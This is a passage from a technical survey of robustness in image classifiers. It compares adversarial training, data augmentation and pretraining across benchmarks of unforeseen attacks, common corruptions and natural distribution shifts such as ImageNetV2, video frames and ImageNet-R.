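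The theorem depends on a special arrangement in which each attack destroys exactly the evidence that the other leaves intact, and the classifier has no other evidence to use. Tramèr and Boneh say that their distribution is much simpler than real data and does not necessarily show that the problem is unavoidable in practice.

For natural factors, human performance is a useful check. If a person can tell a stop sign from a speed-limit sign at dusk, in rain, and at dusk in the rain, then the pictures still contain enough information to tell them apart, and robustness to dusk and robustness to rain are not mutually exclusive for that task. People handle many such combinations every day. Where they fail, as with a sign in dense fog at night, the picture may no longer contain enough information to determine the right answer, and the set should probably exclude such pictures.

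This check has limits. A driver also uses motion, memory and the layout of the road, which a single photograph may not provide. Everyday experience also reflects average performance more than the worst case. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would get about one in ten attacked CIFAR-10 pictures wrong, which suggests that human vision isn't robust to every small change. Training may also fail to find a good classifier even if one exists.

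Some of the gap that Tramèr and Boneh measured seems to come from training. On CIFAR-10, rotating a picture leaves black pixels at its edges. A simple program could detect these pixels and send rotated pictures to the rotation specialist and all others to the L-infinity specialist. This would achieve the best possible average accuracy over the two attacks, but the network trained on both did not learn to do it. The networks trained on two attacks also fit their training pictures perfectly, so their errors were on new pictures. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that these networks may have memorized examples because they failed to learn features robust to both attacks.

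The theorem shows that adding families can be impossible in principle, but it gives little reason to think this applies to ordinary light and weather. The practical drawbacks of a wider set are better documented.

### A network that knows the size of the attack

That drawback appears even when only the radius of a single norm ball grows. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained separate networks at five L-infinity radii and tested each at all five. The table gives the networks' accuracy on CIFAR-10. The last two rows show their proposed remedy, a single network that takes the radius as an extra input.

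| Training | No attack | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.1 | 57.9 | 8.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 32.4 |
| Radius 1/255 | 93.1 | 86.8 | 76.8 | 51.0 | 20.5 | 65.6 |
| Radius 2/255 | 91.1 | 85.8 | 79.3 | 61.4 | 28.7 | 69.3 |
| Radius 4/255 | 88.5 | 83.9 | 78.6 | 65.5 | 36.6 | 70.6 |
| Radius 8/255 | 84.1 | 80.3 | 75.8 | 65.7 | 43.1 | 69.8 |
| Single network, given the true radius | 93.9 | 87.5 | 80.5 | 66.4 | 45.2 | 74.7 |
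| Single network, always given 8/255 | 87.4 | 83.7 | 79.6 | 69.8 | 45.2 | 73.1 |

At every radius but one, the best of the five separate networks was the one trained at that radius. The exception was 4/255, where the network trained at 8/255 was slightly ahead. The largest ball contains every picture in the smaller ones, so a network trained on it is also trained for milder attacks. Yet it was not the best network for those attacks, and it scored 11 points lower on unaltered pictures than an ordinary network.

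Hou and Liu's Threat Conditional Network shares most of its weights across all radii. A small added module converts the radius ε into a set of scale factors Γ(ε) and offsets B(ε), which adjust the network's internal features F(x):

$$\big(1+\Gamma(\epsilon)\big)\odot F(x)+B(\epsilon)$$

The symbol ⊙ means that each group of features gets its own factor. The radius varies at random in training, and the network learns a different adjustment for each radius. The module adds only 4.6% to the number of weights. When the radius varied in training but was not an input to the network, the average was 71.2%, so the adjustment itself seems to help.

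The network takes the attack's strength as an input, but in use that strength is unknown. Always setting the input to 8/255 still gave an average of 73.1%, higher than any of the separate networks, but accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 93.9% to 87.4%. The method was also much less successful on Tiny-ImageNet, a harder collection with more classes. With the larger of two network designs, it scored 21.8% at 8/255, compared with 39.6% for a network trained at that radius.

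All the radii belong to one norm, so the method covers a range of strengths within one family but not new families. It might suit weather better than attackers, because a car can estimate visibility or rainfall with a sensor and pass the reading to the network. Hou and Liu tested it only on pixel changes and, in a smaller experiment, on word substitutions in news articles, so its value for fog is unknown.

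## Does robustness to one family carry over to others?

A perturbation set wouldn't need to contain every natural variant if training on a few families also protected a network against the rest. For example, a network trained against an attacker who changes the fine texture of objects may learn to rely on their outlines, which also survive light fog, recoloring and a low-quality camera. The developer could then keep the list of families short and avoid the wrong labels and lost accuracy that come with a very wide set.

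Training against a single family gave discouraging results in Laidlaw and colleagues' experiments, where a classifier trained on spatial attacks was less than 4% accurate on each of the other attacks listed. Larger experiments are more favorable, but their scores depend on whether the changes are random or worst-case and whether the evaluator reports the mean over several attacks or the lowest result. A defense may do well on one of these measures and badly on another, which explains several apparent contradictions in the literature.

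### Scoring attacks of unequal strength

For the first version of their benchmark, Kang and colleagues trained 48 networks on ImageNet-100, each against one of eight attacks: L-infinity, L2, L1, JPEG, the elastic warp, fog, snow and Gabor noise, which covers the picture with small striped patches. They then tested the networks against all eight attacks at a range of strengths.

Raw accuracies from such a test are hard to compare. At the highest strength, the best network trained against fog was still 64.7% accurate under fog, while the best one trained against the JPEG attack was 1.1% accurate under that attack. Kang and colleagues therefore divide by what specialized training can achieve. For an attack A and six strengths ε₁ to ε₆, a network's score is

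$$\mathrm{UAR}(A)=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)}$$

where Acc is the network's accuracy under the attack and ATA is the best accuracy that any network reached after training against that attack. For the elastic warp, the six reference accuracies run from 85.9% down to 22.5% and average 67%. A network that averages 33.5% under the warp therefore scores 50.

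Testing at a single strength can be misleading, so the evaluation uses six. For example, a network trained against L2 changes seemed to resist mild warps well, but stronger warps showed that little of its robustness had transferred.

The table gives scores for networks trained on L-infinity changes, L2 changes or both. The last column is the mean score over the other six attacks, which none of these networks trained on. L-infinity radii are in steps on the 0-to-255 scale, and "unaltered" is ordinary accuracy in percent.

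| Training | Unaltered | L-infinity score | L2 score | Mean of six unforeseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7 | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| L-infinity, radius 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| L-infinity, radius 16 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| L-infinity, radius 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| L2, radius 1,200 | 82.3 | 72.9 | 82.0 | 46.8 |
| L2, radius 2,400 | 76.8 | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |
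| Both, radii 16 and 4,800 | 68.4 | 81.5 | 87.9 | 50.9 |

Robustness to one family can clearly carry over to others. L2 training raised the mean unforeseen score from 14.0 to 50.7. Scores improved substantially on every attack except fog, even on warp, snow and Gabor noise, which look nothing like a small change to each pixel. The mean probably overstates transfer to distant families, because two of the six attacks are more similar to L2 than the rest. L1 limits the total change to the pixels, and JPEG limits the change to each frequency component.

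Transfer is also far from complete. For every attack, the best network in the study scored above 80, and often above 90. A developer who knew which attack to expect could do much better than one who relied on L2 training.

In the L-infinity rows, as the training radius grew from 4 to 32, the score on L-infinity attacks rose from 72.1 to 88.1, while the mean unforeseen score fell from 42.3 to 31.8. Even the score on L2 attacks dropped by more than 30 points. Kang and colleagues conclude that strong L-infinity training begins to fit that one type of change at the expense of the others. A developer who measured progress only against L-infinity attacks would have chosen one of the networks with the worst transfer.

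Adding a second family to the training didn't help much either. Training on L-infinity and L2 together took twice the computation of L2 training and raised the mean only from 50.7 to 50.9. Another pair made the network worse, even against the attack that was added. A network trained on strong L1 changes alone scored 87 on L1 attacks and 59 on L-infinity attacks. When Kang and colleagues added L-infinity attacks to the training, the scores fell to 62 and 44. The trade-off theorem of Tramèr and Boneh can't explain this drop, because the network trained on L1 alone had the same design and scored better on both attacks, so a better network existed and the joint training failed to find one as good.

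Two methods gave some protection without any worst-case search. AugMix, which blends several randomly altered copies of each training picture, raised the mean unforeseen score of an otherwise ordinary network from 13.2 to 23.2. It used no noise and slightly improved accuracy on unaltered pictures. Pretraining a larger network on about a billion images raised its score from 13.4 to 19.0. Neither method improved the JPEG score, which stayed below 2.

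### Nineteen attacks and a stronger search

In the later version of the benchmark, Kang and colleagues average accuracy under eight core attacks, usually at medium strength, and no longer divide by a reference accuracy. They also test on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, so the new figures are much lower than the old ones and not comparable with them. Some results appear below, as percentages.

| Attack | ResNet-50, ordinary | ResNet-50, L-infinity | ResNet-50, L2 | Vision transformer, L-infinity | DINOv2, no adversarial training |
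|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unaltered) | 76.1 | 54.5 | 56.1 | 76.8 | 86.1 |
| JPEG | 0.0 | 6.9 | 39.7 | 52.6 | 14.3 |
| Warp | 4.4 | 11.8 | 11.9 | 26.3 | 42.6 |
| Wood grain | 6.3 | 23.9 | 19.4 | 47.2 | 39.7 |
| Glitch | 0.4 | 14.4 | 12.2 | 13.8 | 17.7 |
| Polygons | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 8.1 | 46.2 |
| Pixelation | 0.3 | 5.2 | 9.7 | 11.9 | 17.2 |
| Snow | 0.1 | 15.6 | 15.4 | 27.1 | 14.2 |
| Gabor | 0.9 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 19.5 | 29.9 |
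| Mean of eight | 1.6 | 10.0 | 13.9 | 25.8 | 27.7 |

In a study with four raters per picture, people chose the right label for 91.2% of attacked pictures and 95.4% of unaltered ones. The glitch attack was the hardest for them, at 80.2%. The attacks therefore mostly preserve the label, and the low scores are real failures.

Kang and colleagues recommend L2 training as a baseline because its mean of 13.9% is higher than the 10.0% of L-infinity training. That advantage comes entirely from the JPEG attack. Over the other seven attacks, the mean is 10.2% for L2 training and 10.4% for L-infinity training. The transform that JPEG uses roughly preserves L2 distance, so the JPEG attack may resemble the L2 attack more than its appearance suggests. Both networks also fail almost completely on the polygons, which the mean does not show.

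The most surprising entry is DINOv2, a large network trained on a huge collection of unlabeled pictures, which had the highest mean without any adversarial training. This suggests that good general features can improve robustness to unforeseen perturbations as much as adversarial training does. A comparison of two ConvNeXt generations also supports this. At about 198 million weights, the older version scored 10.6% and the newer one 19.1%, and the newer version differs mainly in its self-supervised pretraining and a new normalization layer.

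But DINOv2's score may depend on weak attacks. Under projected gradient descent, its L-infinity accuracy fell only from 16.7% at a radius of 2/255 to 14.4% at 8/255. Quadrupling the radius should lower accuracy far more, as it did for the L-infinity ResNet-50, which fell from 46.8% to 23.9%. When Kang and colleagues tried AutoAttack, a stronger set of search methods, DINOv2's accuracy was 0.0% at every radius, while the ResNet-50 lost only a few points. The eight core attacks also rely on projected gradient descent, so a better search might lower DINOv2's 27.7% considerably, and probably by more than it would lower the scores of adversarially trained networks.

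Three training methods improved on ordinary adversarial training:

- PixMix, which mixes complex patterns such as fractals into the training pictures, raised the mean on CIFAR-10 from 37.3% to 45.1% when combined with L-infinity training. Accuracy on unaltered pictures rose too, from 89.3% to 91.4%.
- Perceptual adversarial training, tested on 100 classes, reached 26.2%. The best norm-ball result was 25.0% in the full results, though the main text gives 22.6%.
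- A network that generates training noise, which other researchers designed for robustness to several norm balls at once, reached 51.1% on CIFAR-10, compared with 39.8% for L-infinity training.

The last gain is large, but more data achieved the same thing. L-infinity training reached 51.5% with an artificial CIFAR-10 dataset a thousand times the size of the original.

### The worst attack on the list

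An attacker who can choose among families will choose the one a network handles worst, so an average over attacks can make the network look more robust than it is. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 defended models against 180 attacks, covering nine attack types at 20 strengths each. Some of the models had been trained on attacks in the list, so this was an easier test than one with only unforeseen attacks.

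Their main measure, the competitiveness ratio, resembles the normalized score of Kang and colleagues, but it has a mean version and a worst-case version. For a model h and a list K of attacks P,

$$\mathrm{CR}_{\text{avg}}=100\times\mathbb{E}_{P\in K}\left[\frac{\mathrm{acc}(h,P)}{\mathrm{acc}^*(P)}\right],\qquad \mathrm{CR}_{\text{worst}}=100\times\min_{P\in K}\frac{\mathrm{acc}(h,P)}{\mathrm{acc}^*(P)}$$

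where acc* is an estimate of the best accuracy any model could reach on that attack alone. Suppose a model keeps 54% accuracy on an attack where 60% is achievable, and 4% on another where 40% is achievable. Its ratios are 90 and 10, so its average is a respectable 50 and its worst case is 10.

Dai and colleagues found decent average robustness, but on the worst attack every model did worse than random guessing. The position paper on quick updates cites 3.3% accuracy under the worst attack. That figure depends partly on how strong the evaluators let the attacks become, since any defense will fail if the distortion is large enough. The worst-case ratio corrects for this by comparing each model with what is achievable at the same attack strength.

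Their benchmark also measures how abruptly robustness ends. For example, a defender might train against L2 changes up to a radius of 0.50 and then face an attacker who uses 0.51. The stability constant is the largest change in accuracy, relative to the change in difficulty, between a training attack and others of nearly the same difficulty. If the constant is small, an error in the stated radius is fairly harmless, but the constant doesn't measure robustness to a new family of a very different difficulty.

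### When transfer should occur

These experiments show that L2 training transfers further than spatial training, but not why. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* offers a partial explanation. It treats a network f as a feature extractor h followed by a final classifier, and asks how far an attacker can move the features. The variation of h over a threat model T is

$$V(h,T)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\max_{x_1,x_2\in T(x)}\|h(x_1)-h(x_2)\|_2$$

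This is the largest distance between the features of any two permitted versions of x, averaged over pictures. Suppose the defender trained on S(x), and the attacker can use a larger set T(x). Write L_S and L_T for the worst-case risks over the two sets. Then

$$L_T(f)-L_S(f)\le\rho\,\sigma\,V(h,T)$$

where σ limits how fast the final classifier's output can change with the features, and ρ limits how fast the loss can change with that output.

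The proof starts from the original picture x, which belongs to both sets, so its loss is at most the worst loss over S(x). Moving from x to the worst picture in T(x) shifts the features by no more than the largest distance within T(x). The loss can therefore rise by at most ρσ times that distance, and averaging over pictures gives the bound.

But the defender doesn't know T and so can't measure V(h,T). To be useful, the bound needs a link between the variation over S, which the defender can measure, and the variation over T. The paper calls this link an expansion function, an increasing function s with V(h,T) ≤ s(V(h,S)) for every feature extractor the network could learn. It must also shrink to zero as its input does. If such a function exists, reducing the variation over S also lowers an upper bound on the variation over T.

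For norm balls and linear features, such a function exists. For example, doubling the radius of an L2 ball doubles the variation of any linear feature extractor, so s(v) = 2v. The paper proves a similar result for combinations of different norm balls, provided that the extractor doesn't stretch some directions enormously more than others. This works because a norm ball contains changes in every direction, so linear features that hardly vary over one ball can't vary a lot over another.

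A parametric family usually lacks this property. For example, if the feature extractor begins by subtracting the image's average brightness, its features have zero variation under uniform brightness changes, as long as no pixel saturates. The same features may still change a lot when the image is warped. No expansion function s can then link the two variations, because s(0) = 0 would have to be at least as large as a positive number. The theory therefore gives some reason to expect transfer from norm balls, but not from a family that varies only a few factors. That fits the modest success of L2 training, though it doesn't explain why L-infinity training transferred less well at large radii.

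Neural networks aren't linear, so a network can be almost constant inside one ball and change sharply just outside it. The paper checks this by measuring variation in 315 copies of networks saved while training 15 models. For four combinations of L2 and L-infinity sets, a straight line with a fairly small slope lay above all the points. That is encouraging for those sets, but an expansion function has to hold for every network that training might produce. The paper says it is unclear whether such a function exists for neural networks, and that the bound can be loose.

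The theory suggests a training method, variation regularization, which adds a penalty to the usual worst-case loss:

$$\max_{x'\in S(x)}L\big(f(x'),y\big)+\lambda\max_{x',x''\in S(x)}\|h(x')-h(x'')\|_2$$

The penalty uses only the training set S(x). On CIFAR-10 with L-infinity training, it raised union accuracy over several larger or different attacks from 2.48% to 12.59%. Most of the improvement came from attacks that move pixels around, where accuracy rose from 4.38% to 18.62%. Accuracy on unaltered images fell by ten points, from 82.83% to 72.91%. The trade-off was better with L2 training, where union accuracy rose from 0.33% to 11.77% and accuracy on unaltered images fell by only three points. On CIFAR-100, which has more classes, the L-infinity version gained only about one point.

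The penalty works well with perceptual training. At the larger of two training radii, it raised accuracy under the strongest perceptual attack from 9.8% to 30.8% without lowering accuracy on unaltered pictures. Union accuracy over four other attacks, however, rose only from 27.8% to 28.8%. In the later version of the benchmark, Kang and colleagues found that the penalty raised the mean score of perceptual training from 26.2% to 29.5%.

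### Random warps and worst-case warps

Two studies seem to contradict each other about warping. In one, Kang and colleagues trained networks against the elastic warp and tested them with 32 attacks, made up of five types at different strengths. The networks resisted warps much better than other attacks. Once the training warps were strong enough, strengthening them further made the networks more robust to strong warps but less robust to every other type of attack.

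Gulshad, Metzen and Smeulders (2020) got a much more favorable result in *Adversarial and Natural Perturbations for General Robustness*. They trained networks on images altered in one of six ways: elastic deformation, a large dot covering part of the image, noise, a wavy distortion, reduced color or blur. Across five image datasets, training on elastic deformation improved accuracy on almost all the changes the networks hadn't been trained on. The main exception was noise, and on CIFAR-10 the wavy distortion was another.

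Both studies train on "elastic" deformations, but they generate and use them differently. Kang and colleagues searched for the most damaging warp and trained only on attacked pictures. Gulshad and colleagues drew their deformations at random, describe them as a random shear, and trained on a mix of altered and unaltered pictures. They also set the strength of every change so that an ordinary network lost ten points of accuracy. The results can both be true, because one study found that training on random, mild changes helped with other changes of that kind, while the other found that strong worst-case training did not help with other worst-case changes.

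Gulshad and colleagues also report that training on random changes protected networks against adversarial examples. On two datasets of animal and object pictures, the loss of accuracy under attack shrank from ten points to two or three. But the attack, like every other change in the study, was limited to a ten-point drop in accuracy. The usual attacks reduce an ordinary network's accuracy to almost nothing, so they are much harder to withstand.

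In the later benchmark of Kang and colleagues, the search method made a large difference. In one comparison, a random search with 1,000 tries per picture left accuracy at 74.1%, while a gradient search reduced it to 7.2%. The benchmark also allows a direct test of the two kinds of training, because each attack has a random version and an optimized one. The table compares ResNet-50 networks on both versions and also gives a normalized error on the common corruptions of Hendrycks and Dietterich, where lower is better.

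| Training | Accuracy, random versions | Accuracy, worst-case versions | Error on common corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.2 | 1.6 | 76.7 |
| AugMix | 59.1 | 3.5 | 65.7 |
| DeepAugment | 60.2 | 3.0 | 61.1 |
| L-infinity adversarial | 40.6 | 10.0 | 85.1 |
| L2 adversarial | 43.2 | 13.9 | 89.0 |

AugMix and DeepAugment, which alter training images at random, did better on random changes but barely helped in the worst case. Adversarial training did the reverse. A developer worried about weather would pick a different network from this table than one worried about attackers.

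### Does adversarial training help with ordinary corruptions?

Other results are more favorable to adversarial training than the last two rows of the table. In Wong and Kolter's experiments on CIFAR-10, L-infinity training raised accuracy on twelve corruptions by about four points. The size of the training radius may explain part of the difference. According to *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021), norm-ball training with a suitable radius is a strong baseline for robustness to common corruptions.

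Training at large radii made the ImageNet networks in the table less accurate on unaltered pictures. Random versions of the attacks lowered the L2 network's accuracy by 13 points from 56.1%, and the ordinary network's by 21 points from 76.1%. Strong L2 training therefore made the network less sensitive to random changes, but it lost more accuracy on unaltered pictures than it gained in robustness. A smaller radius could keep some of the benefit while losing less accuracy.

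Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, give the most detailed account of when robustness from training on randomly altered pictures transfers to other corruptions. They noticed that networks trained on pictures with geometric changes resisted motion blur, although motion blur was not one of the listed alterations. The training method overlaid several copies of each picture, and slightly shifted copies look like a blur when overlaid, so the training data contained something very similar to motion blur.

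They turned this observation into a measurement. For a given change t, they apply it to many pictures and record how much it moves a network's internal features on average, which gives a vector f(t). They then sample a large set 𝔸 of training changes a and find the one whose vector comes closest to that of the average example of a corruption c:

$$d_{\mathrm{MSD}}=\min_{a\in\mathbb{A}}\big\|f(a)-\mathbb{E}_c[f(c)]\big\|$$

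The minimum matters because a network can learn from rare examples. In one experiment, Mintun and colleagues trained networks on mixtures of impulse noise and motion blur and tested them on impulse noise. The error stayed low until the share of impulse noise was almost zero. A training method therefore needs only an occasional picture that resembles the corruption, which favors methods that produce a wide variety of changes.

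In one study, robustness transferred mostly between changes that look alike. The study trained networks with all 512 combinations of nine basic changes and tested them on 15 common corruptions. For 12 of the 15, the distance between the training changes and the corruption predicted the error well, with a rank correlation above 0.6. Brightness was an exception.

If this is right, gains on a familiar benchmark should shrink on corruptions that look different. To test this, Mintun and colleagues made 30 new corruptions from image filters and kept the ten least similar to the old benchmark. They adjusted the strengths so that an ordinary network had nearly the same error on both sets, and fixed the procedure before looking at any training method's results. The table gives error rates on ImageNet.

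| Training | Error, familiar corruptions | Error, dissimilar corruptions | Gain over ordinary, familiar | Gain over ordinary, dissimilar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1 | 57.7 | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| Stylized pictures | 52.4 | 55.8 | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 |

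Every method did worse on the dissimilar set. Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches, and AugMix did equally well on the familiar benchmark, but on the dissimilar set Patch Gaussian lost almost all of its advantage while AugMix kept more than half. Broader methods generally kept more of their advantage, which supports variety in training but not the idea that a network becomes robust in general.

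The remaining gains were uneven. All the methods helped a lot with a corruption called blue sample noise and very little with one called inverse sparkles. If the new set had left out blue sample noise and a checkerboard pattern, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have done no better than ordinary training, so a slightly different choice of corruptions could have reversed the verdict on either method. Five robust models that don't rely mainly on altered training images showed no consistent decline on the new set, so the new corruptions weren't just harder.

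### Starting from a pretrained network

Most of these experiments trained networks from scratch. Developers now often adapt a network pretrained on a large dataset to a smaller task. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) examines adversarial training in this setting across 1,440 configurations, which combine 40 pretrained networks, two training objectives, three ways of adapting the network and six small datasets. Training always used L-infinity changes of up to 4/255. The tests covered unaltered pictures, L-infinity, L2 and L1 attacks, and a group of common corruptions.

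The best results are high for this field. On two of the datasets, the best configuration was more than 80% accurate on every type of test. The best configuration overall scored 19.79 out of a possible 30 across all datasets and tests, an average accuracy of 66%. It used a convolutional network pretrained without adversarial training on a large labeled dataset. Adversarially pretrained networks performed better only when the adaptation was brief or changed just the final layer.

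Performance on the different tests was also correlated. For each pair of tests, the guide ranks the configurations on both and computes the correlation between the rankings. The average size of these correlations was 0.795 overall, 0.850 for large networks and 0.611 for small ones. A developer could therefore use one kind of test to make a reasonable first selection of configurations.

The 0.795 correlation does not measure how much robustness transfers. A better pretrained network tends to do better at everything, which produces a high correlation even if L-infinity training adds nothing on other tests. One of the five tests also uses unaltered pictures, and three of the other four are norm balls. Measuring transfer would require comparing the same networks with and without L-infinity training, as Kang and colleagues did. The more useful finding is that the choice of pretrained network matters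 so much, which agrees with the strong results of DINOv2 and the newer ConvNeXt.

### How researchers chose the held-out families

Researchers specified every family used as a surprise in these experiments, and their selection wasn't neutral. Kang and colleagues wanted attacks that were fast, could be optimized with gradients, worked on any image dataset and had an adjustable strength. Those requirements are sensible for a benchmark, but they exclude a flooded road, a sticker that someone has to print and most other changes to a physical scene. Mintun and colleagues chose more systematically, by distance from an existing benchmark, but still started from filters that programmers had published online.

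The number of families is also small. Mintun and colleagues compare the changes used in training to a training set and the corruptions to a test set. By this analogy, a benchmark with 50,000 pictures and 15 corruptions has only 15 test examples. They recommend setting aside dissimilar corruptions for a final test.

Passing such a small test establishes little. Suppose a defense withstood all eight core attacks of the later benchmark, and these were a random sample of the families it would meet in use. A defense that fails on 31% of families would still pass eight random ones about 5% of the time, since 0.69⁸ ≈ 0.05. The result would therefore show, with 95% confidence, only that the defense fails on less than about 31% of families. Passing all nineteen attacks would lower the limit to about 15%. Even these limits are too optimistic for natural variation, because there is no list of its families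 from which to draw a random sample.

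## Does robustness to constructed changes carry over to real data?

Researchers had to describe every change in those tests, including the ones they kept out of training. Unedited photographs are a more direct test because they also differ in ways nobody has parameterized. In 2020, Taori and colleagues found that robustness to constructed changes rarely carried over to such photographs, with some exceptions. Some later results are more favorable.

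### Separating robustness from accuracy

A classifier may do well on shifted pictures simply because it is more accurate in general. In an example from Taori and colleagues, one model falls from 80% accuracy on the standard test to 75% on the shifted test, and another falls from 90% to 76%. The second model is slightly more accurate on the shifted pictures, even though its accuracy dropped by 14 points, compared with 5 for the first.

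To correct for this, they compare each model with ordinary models of the same standard accuracy. Let acc₁ be accuracy on the standard test and acc₂ accuracy on the shifted one. The function β gives the shifted accuracy that an ordinary model with a given standard accuracy typically reaches. The effective robustness of a model f is

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)\big)$$

They fit β as a straight line through the accuracies of 78 standard models, after replacing each accuracy p with log(p/(1 − p)). On that scale, going from 98% to 99%, which halves the errors, is a much bigger step than going from 50% to 51%.

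Suppose ordinary models with 80% standard accuracy usually reach 66% on the shifted test, and those with 90% reach 76%. The first model in the example has an effective robustness of 75 − 66 = 9 percentage points, and the second has none.

A method can raise effective robustness and still make a model worse. Taori and colleagues therefore also measure relative robustness, which compares a model f′ with the model f from which the method produced it:

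$$\tau(f')=\mathrm{acc}_2(f')-\mathrm{acc}_2(f)$$

If the first model were a specially trained version of the second, its relative robustness would be 75 − 76 = −1. It would be less accurate than the original on both tests, so a developer would do better to keep the original. A useful method has to raise both measures.

### Little transfer in 204 models

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Of these models, 86 used some method for improving robustness and 30 were trained on far more data than the usual ImageNet set. On ImageNetV2, the standard models lay almost exactly on the fitted line, and most of the robust models lay close to it. Among the nonstandard models, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with robustness to image corruptions and −0.05 with robustness to Lp attacks, so a network could withstand pixel changes unusually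 well but do no better than expected on new photographs.

One network in the study had trained on pictures with altered color saturation. When the test pictures had altered saturation, it lost only 1 point of accuracy, while an ordinary network lost 12. But on a test with neighboring video frames, the saturation-trained network lost 18 points and the ordinary network lost 19.

The study's appendix repeats the correlations for all seven natural shifts, with nearly the same values for ImageNetV2.

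| Natural test | What differs | Correlation with corruption robustness | Correlation with Lp robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | New photographs, collected in the same way | 0.25 | −0.04 |
| ObjectNet | Objects in a variety of scenes | 0.06 | −0.19 |
| ImageNet-Vid, single frames | Stills from video | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| YouTube, single frames | Stills from video | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| ImageNet-Vid, worst nearby frame | Small changes between frames | 0.65 | 0.84 |
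| YouTube, worst nearby frame | Small changes between frames | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs that fooled one ResNet-50 | 0.02 | −0.12 |

Averaging over corruptions hides large differences between them. Robustness to fog had a correlation of about −0.6 with robustness to nearby video frames, probably because adversarially trained networks do well on the frames and badly on fog. Training on a change may not help even when the correlation is high. In one version of the test, robustness to brightness had a correlation of 0.56 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, the highest of any constructed change. But a network trained on brightened pictures had an effective robustness of −0.28 points on ImageNetV2.

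### Video frames

Adversarial training did help with video. On the worst-frame tests, which compare a clear frame with about 20 of its neighbors, adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on ImageNet-Vid and 4.9 on the YouTube videos.

The adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks had an average relative robustness of −8.5 and −0.7 points. They lost less accuracy than an ordinary ResNet-50 between the clear frame and the worst one, but they started out so much less accurate that the ordinary network usually still did better on the worst frame.

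In these two tests, the changes are small and the scoring is worst-case, which is about as close to a norm ball as real data gets. So it is not surprising that norm-ball training transferred better to them than to ObjectNet, where the whole scene changes.

A simpler constructed change, JPEG compression, also helped on video. A ResNet-50 trained on compressed pictures gained 5.4 points of effective robustness and 6.3 of relative robustness on single frames from YouTube videos. Online video is also compressed, so this training may have prepared the model for part of what made the frames difficult. The same kind of training had no consistent benefit on the other natural shifts.

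### Paintings, blur and French shops

*The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) introduced four new datasets and reached a more optimistic conclusion about constructed changes. The best known, ImageNet-R, has 30,000 paintings, cartoons, toys, embroideries and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. The people who assembled ImageNet were told to collect only photographs, so a network trained on it has seen few such pictures.

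Taori and colleagues added ImageNet-R to their study, and adversarial training had its best result on that dataset. One adversarially trained network, which also had layers that filter noise out of its internal features, reached an effective robustness of 22.7 points and a relative robustness of 5.7. This was a real improvement on unedited pictures, but it did not extend to ImageNetV2, where the study's three networks from the same research group had an effective robustness between −0.1 and 0.6 points.

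Hendrycks and colleagues tested a different adversarially trained network, a ResNet-50 trained with an L-infinity radius of 4/255, and got a worse result. The table gives error rates in percent.

| Training | Error, photographs | Error, renditions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 7.9 | 63.9 | 56.0 |
| L-infinity adversarial | 25.1 | 68.6 | 43.5 |
| Pretraining on ten times as much labeled data | 7.0 | 62.8 | 55.8 |
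| Pictures restyled as artworks | 8.9 | 58.5 | 49.6 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 8.0 | 53.2 | 45.2 |
| Larger network (ResNet-152) | 6.8 | 58.7 | 51.9 |

Adversarial training narrowed the gap between photographs and renditions more than any other method in the table, but only because the error on photographs tripled, while the error on renditions rose by nearly five points. The noise-filtering layers or the network design may explain why the other network did better, so the 22.7 points are weak evidence that adversarial training alone helps. DeepAugment with AugMix cut the error on renditions by more than ten points and barely affected the error on photographs.

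Hendrycks and colleagues attribute the improvement to networks relying less on texture. Ordinary networks rely heavily on texture to recognize objects, but a painted dog has the outline of a dog and the texture of paint. Random alterations that spoil the texture of training pictures push a network to use other clues. They also found that every method that had helped with artificial corruptions helped with real blur, which they tested on 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr.

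The methods gave almost no benefit on other shifts. One dataset contains Google Street View pictures of shopfronts, and the task is to identify the type of business. A network trained on North American shops had an error of 27.2% on similar pictures, 28.6% on pictures from an older camera and 56.7% on shops in France. AugMix lowered the error in France only to 55.4%, and DeepAugment raised it to 59.1%. French shops have different buildings and signs, and blurring or recoloring pictures of North American shops can't reproduce those differences. In a fourth dataset, on clothing, no method did much to reduce the extra error caused by changes in size, viewpoint and how much of a garment was hidden.

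These results fit what Mintun and colleagues found for artificial corruptions. Training on constructed changes helps with a real change that resembles them, such as blur, a loss of texture or a slight movement between frames. It does little when the content of the scene changes. But this explanation came after the results. A stronger test would be to measure how closely a natural shift resembles the training changes, predict the gain, and only then train the networks.

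Gains may also be hard to detect on ImageNetV2. Most networks lose 11 to 14 points of accuracy on it, but Hendrycks and colleagues cite an analysis that traced much of this drop to statistical biases in how the test set was built. Correcting for these biases reduced the drop to 3.6 points, which leaves little for any training method to recover.

### Do wider families transfer better?

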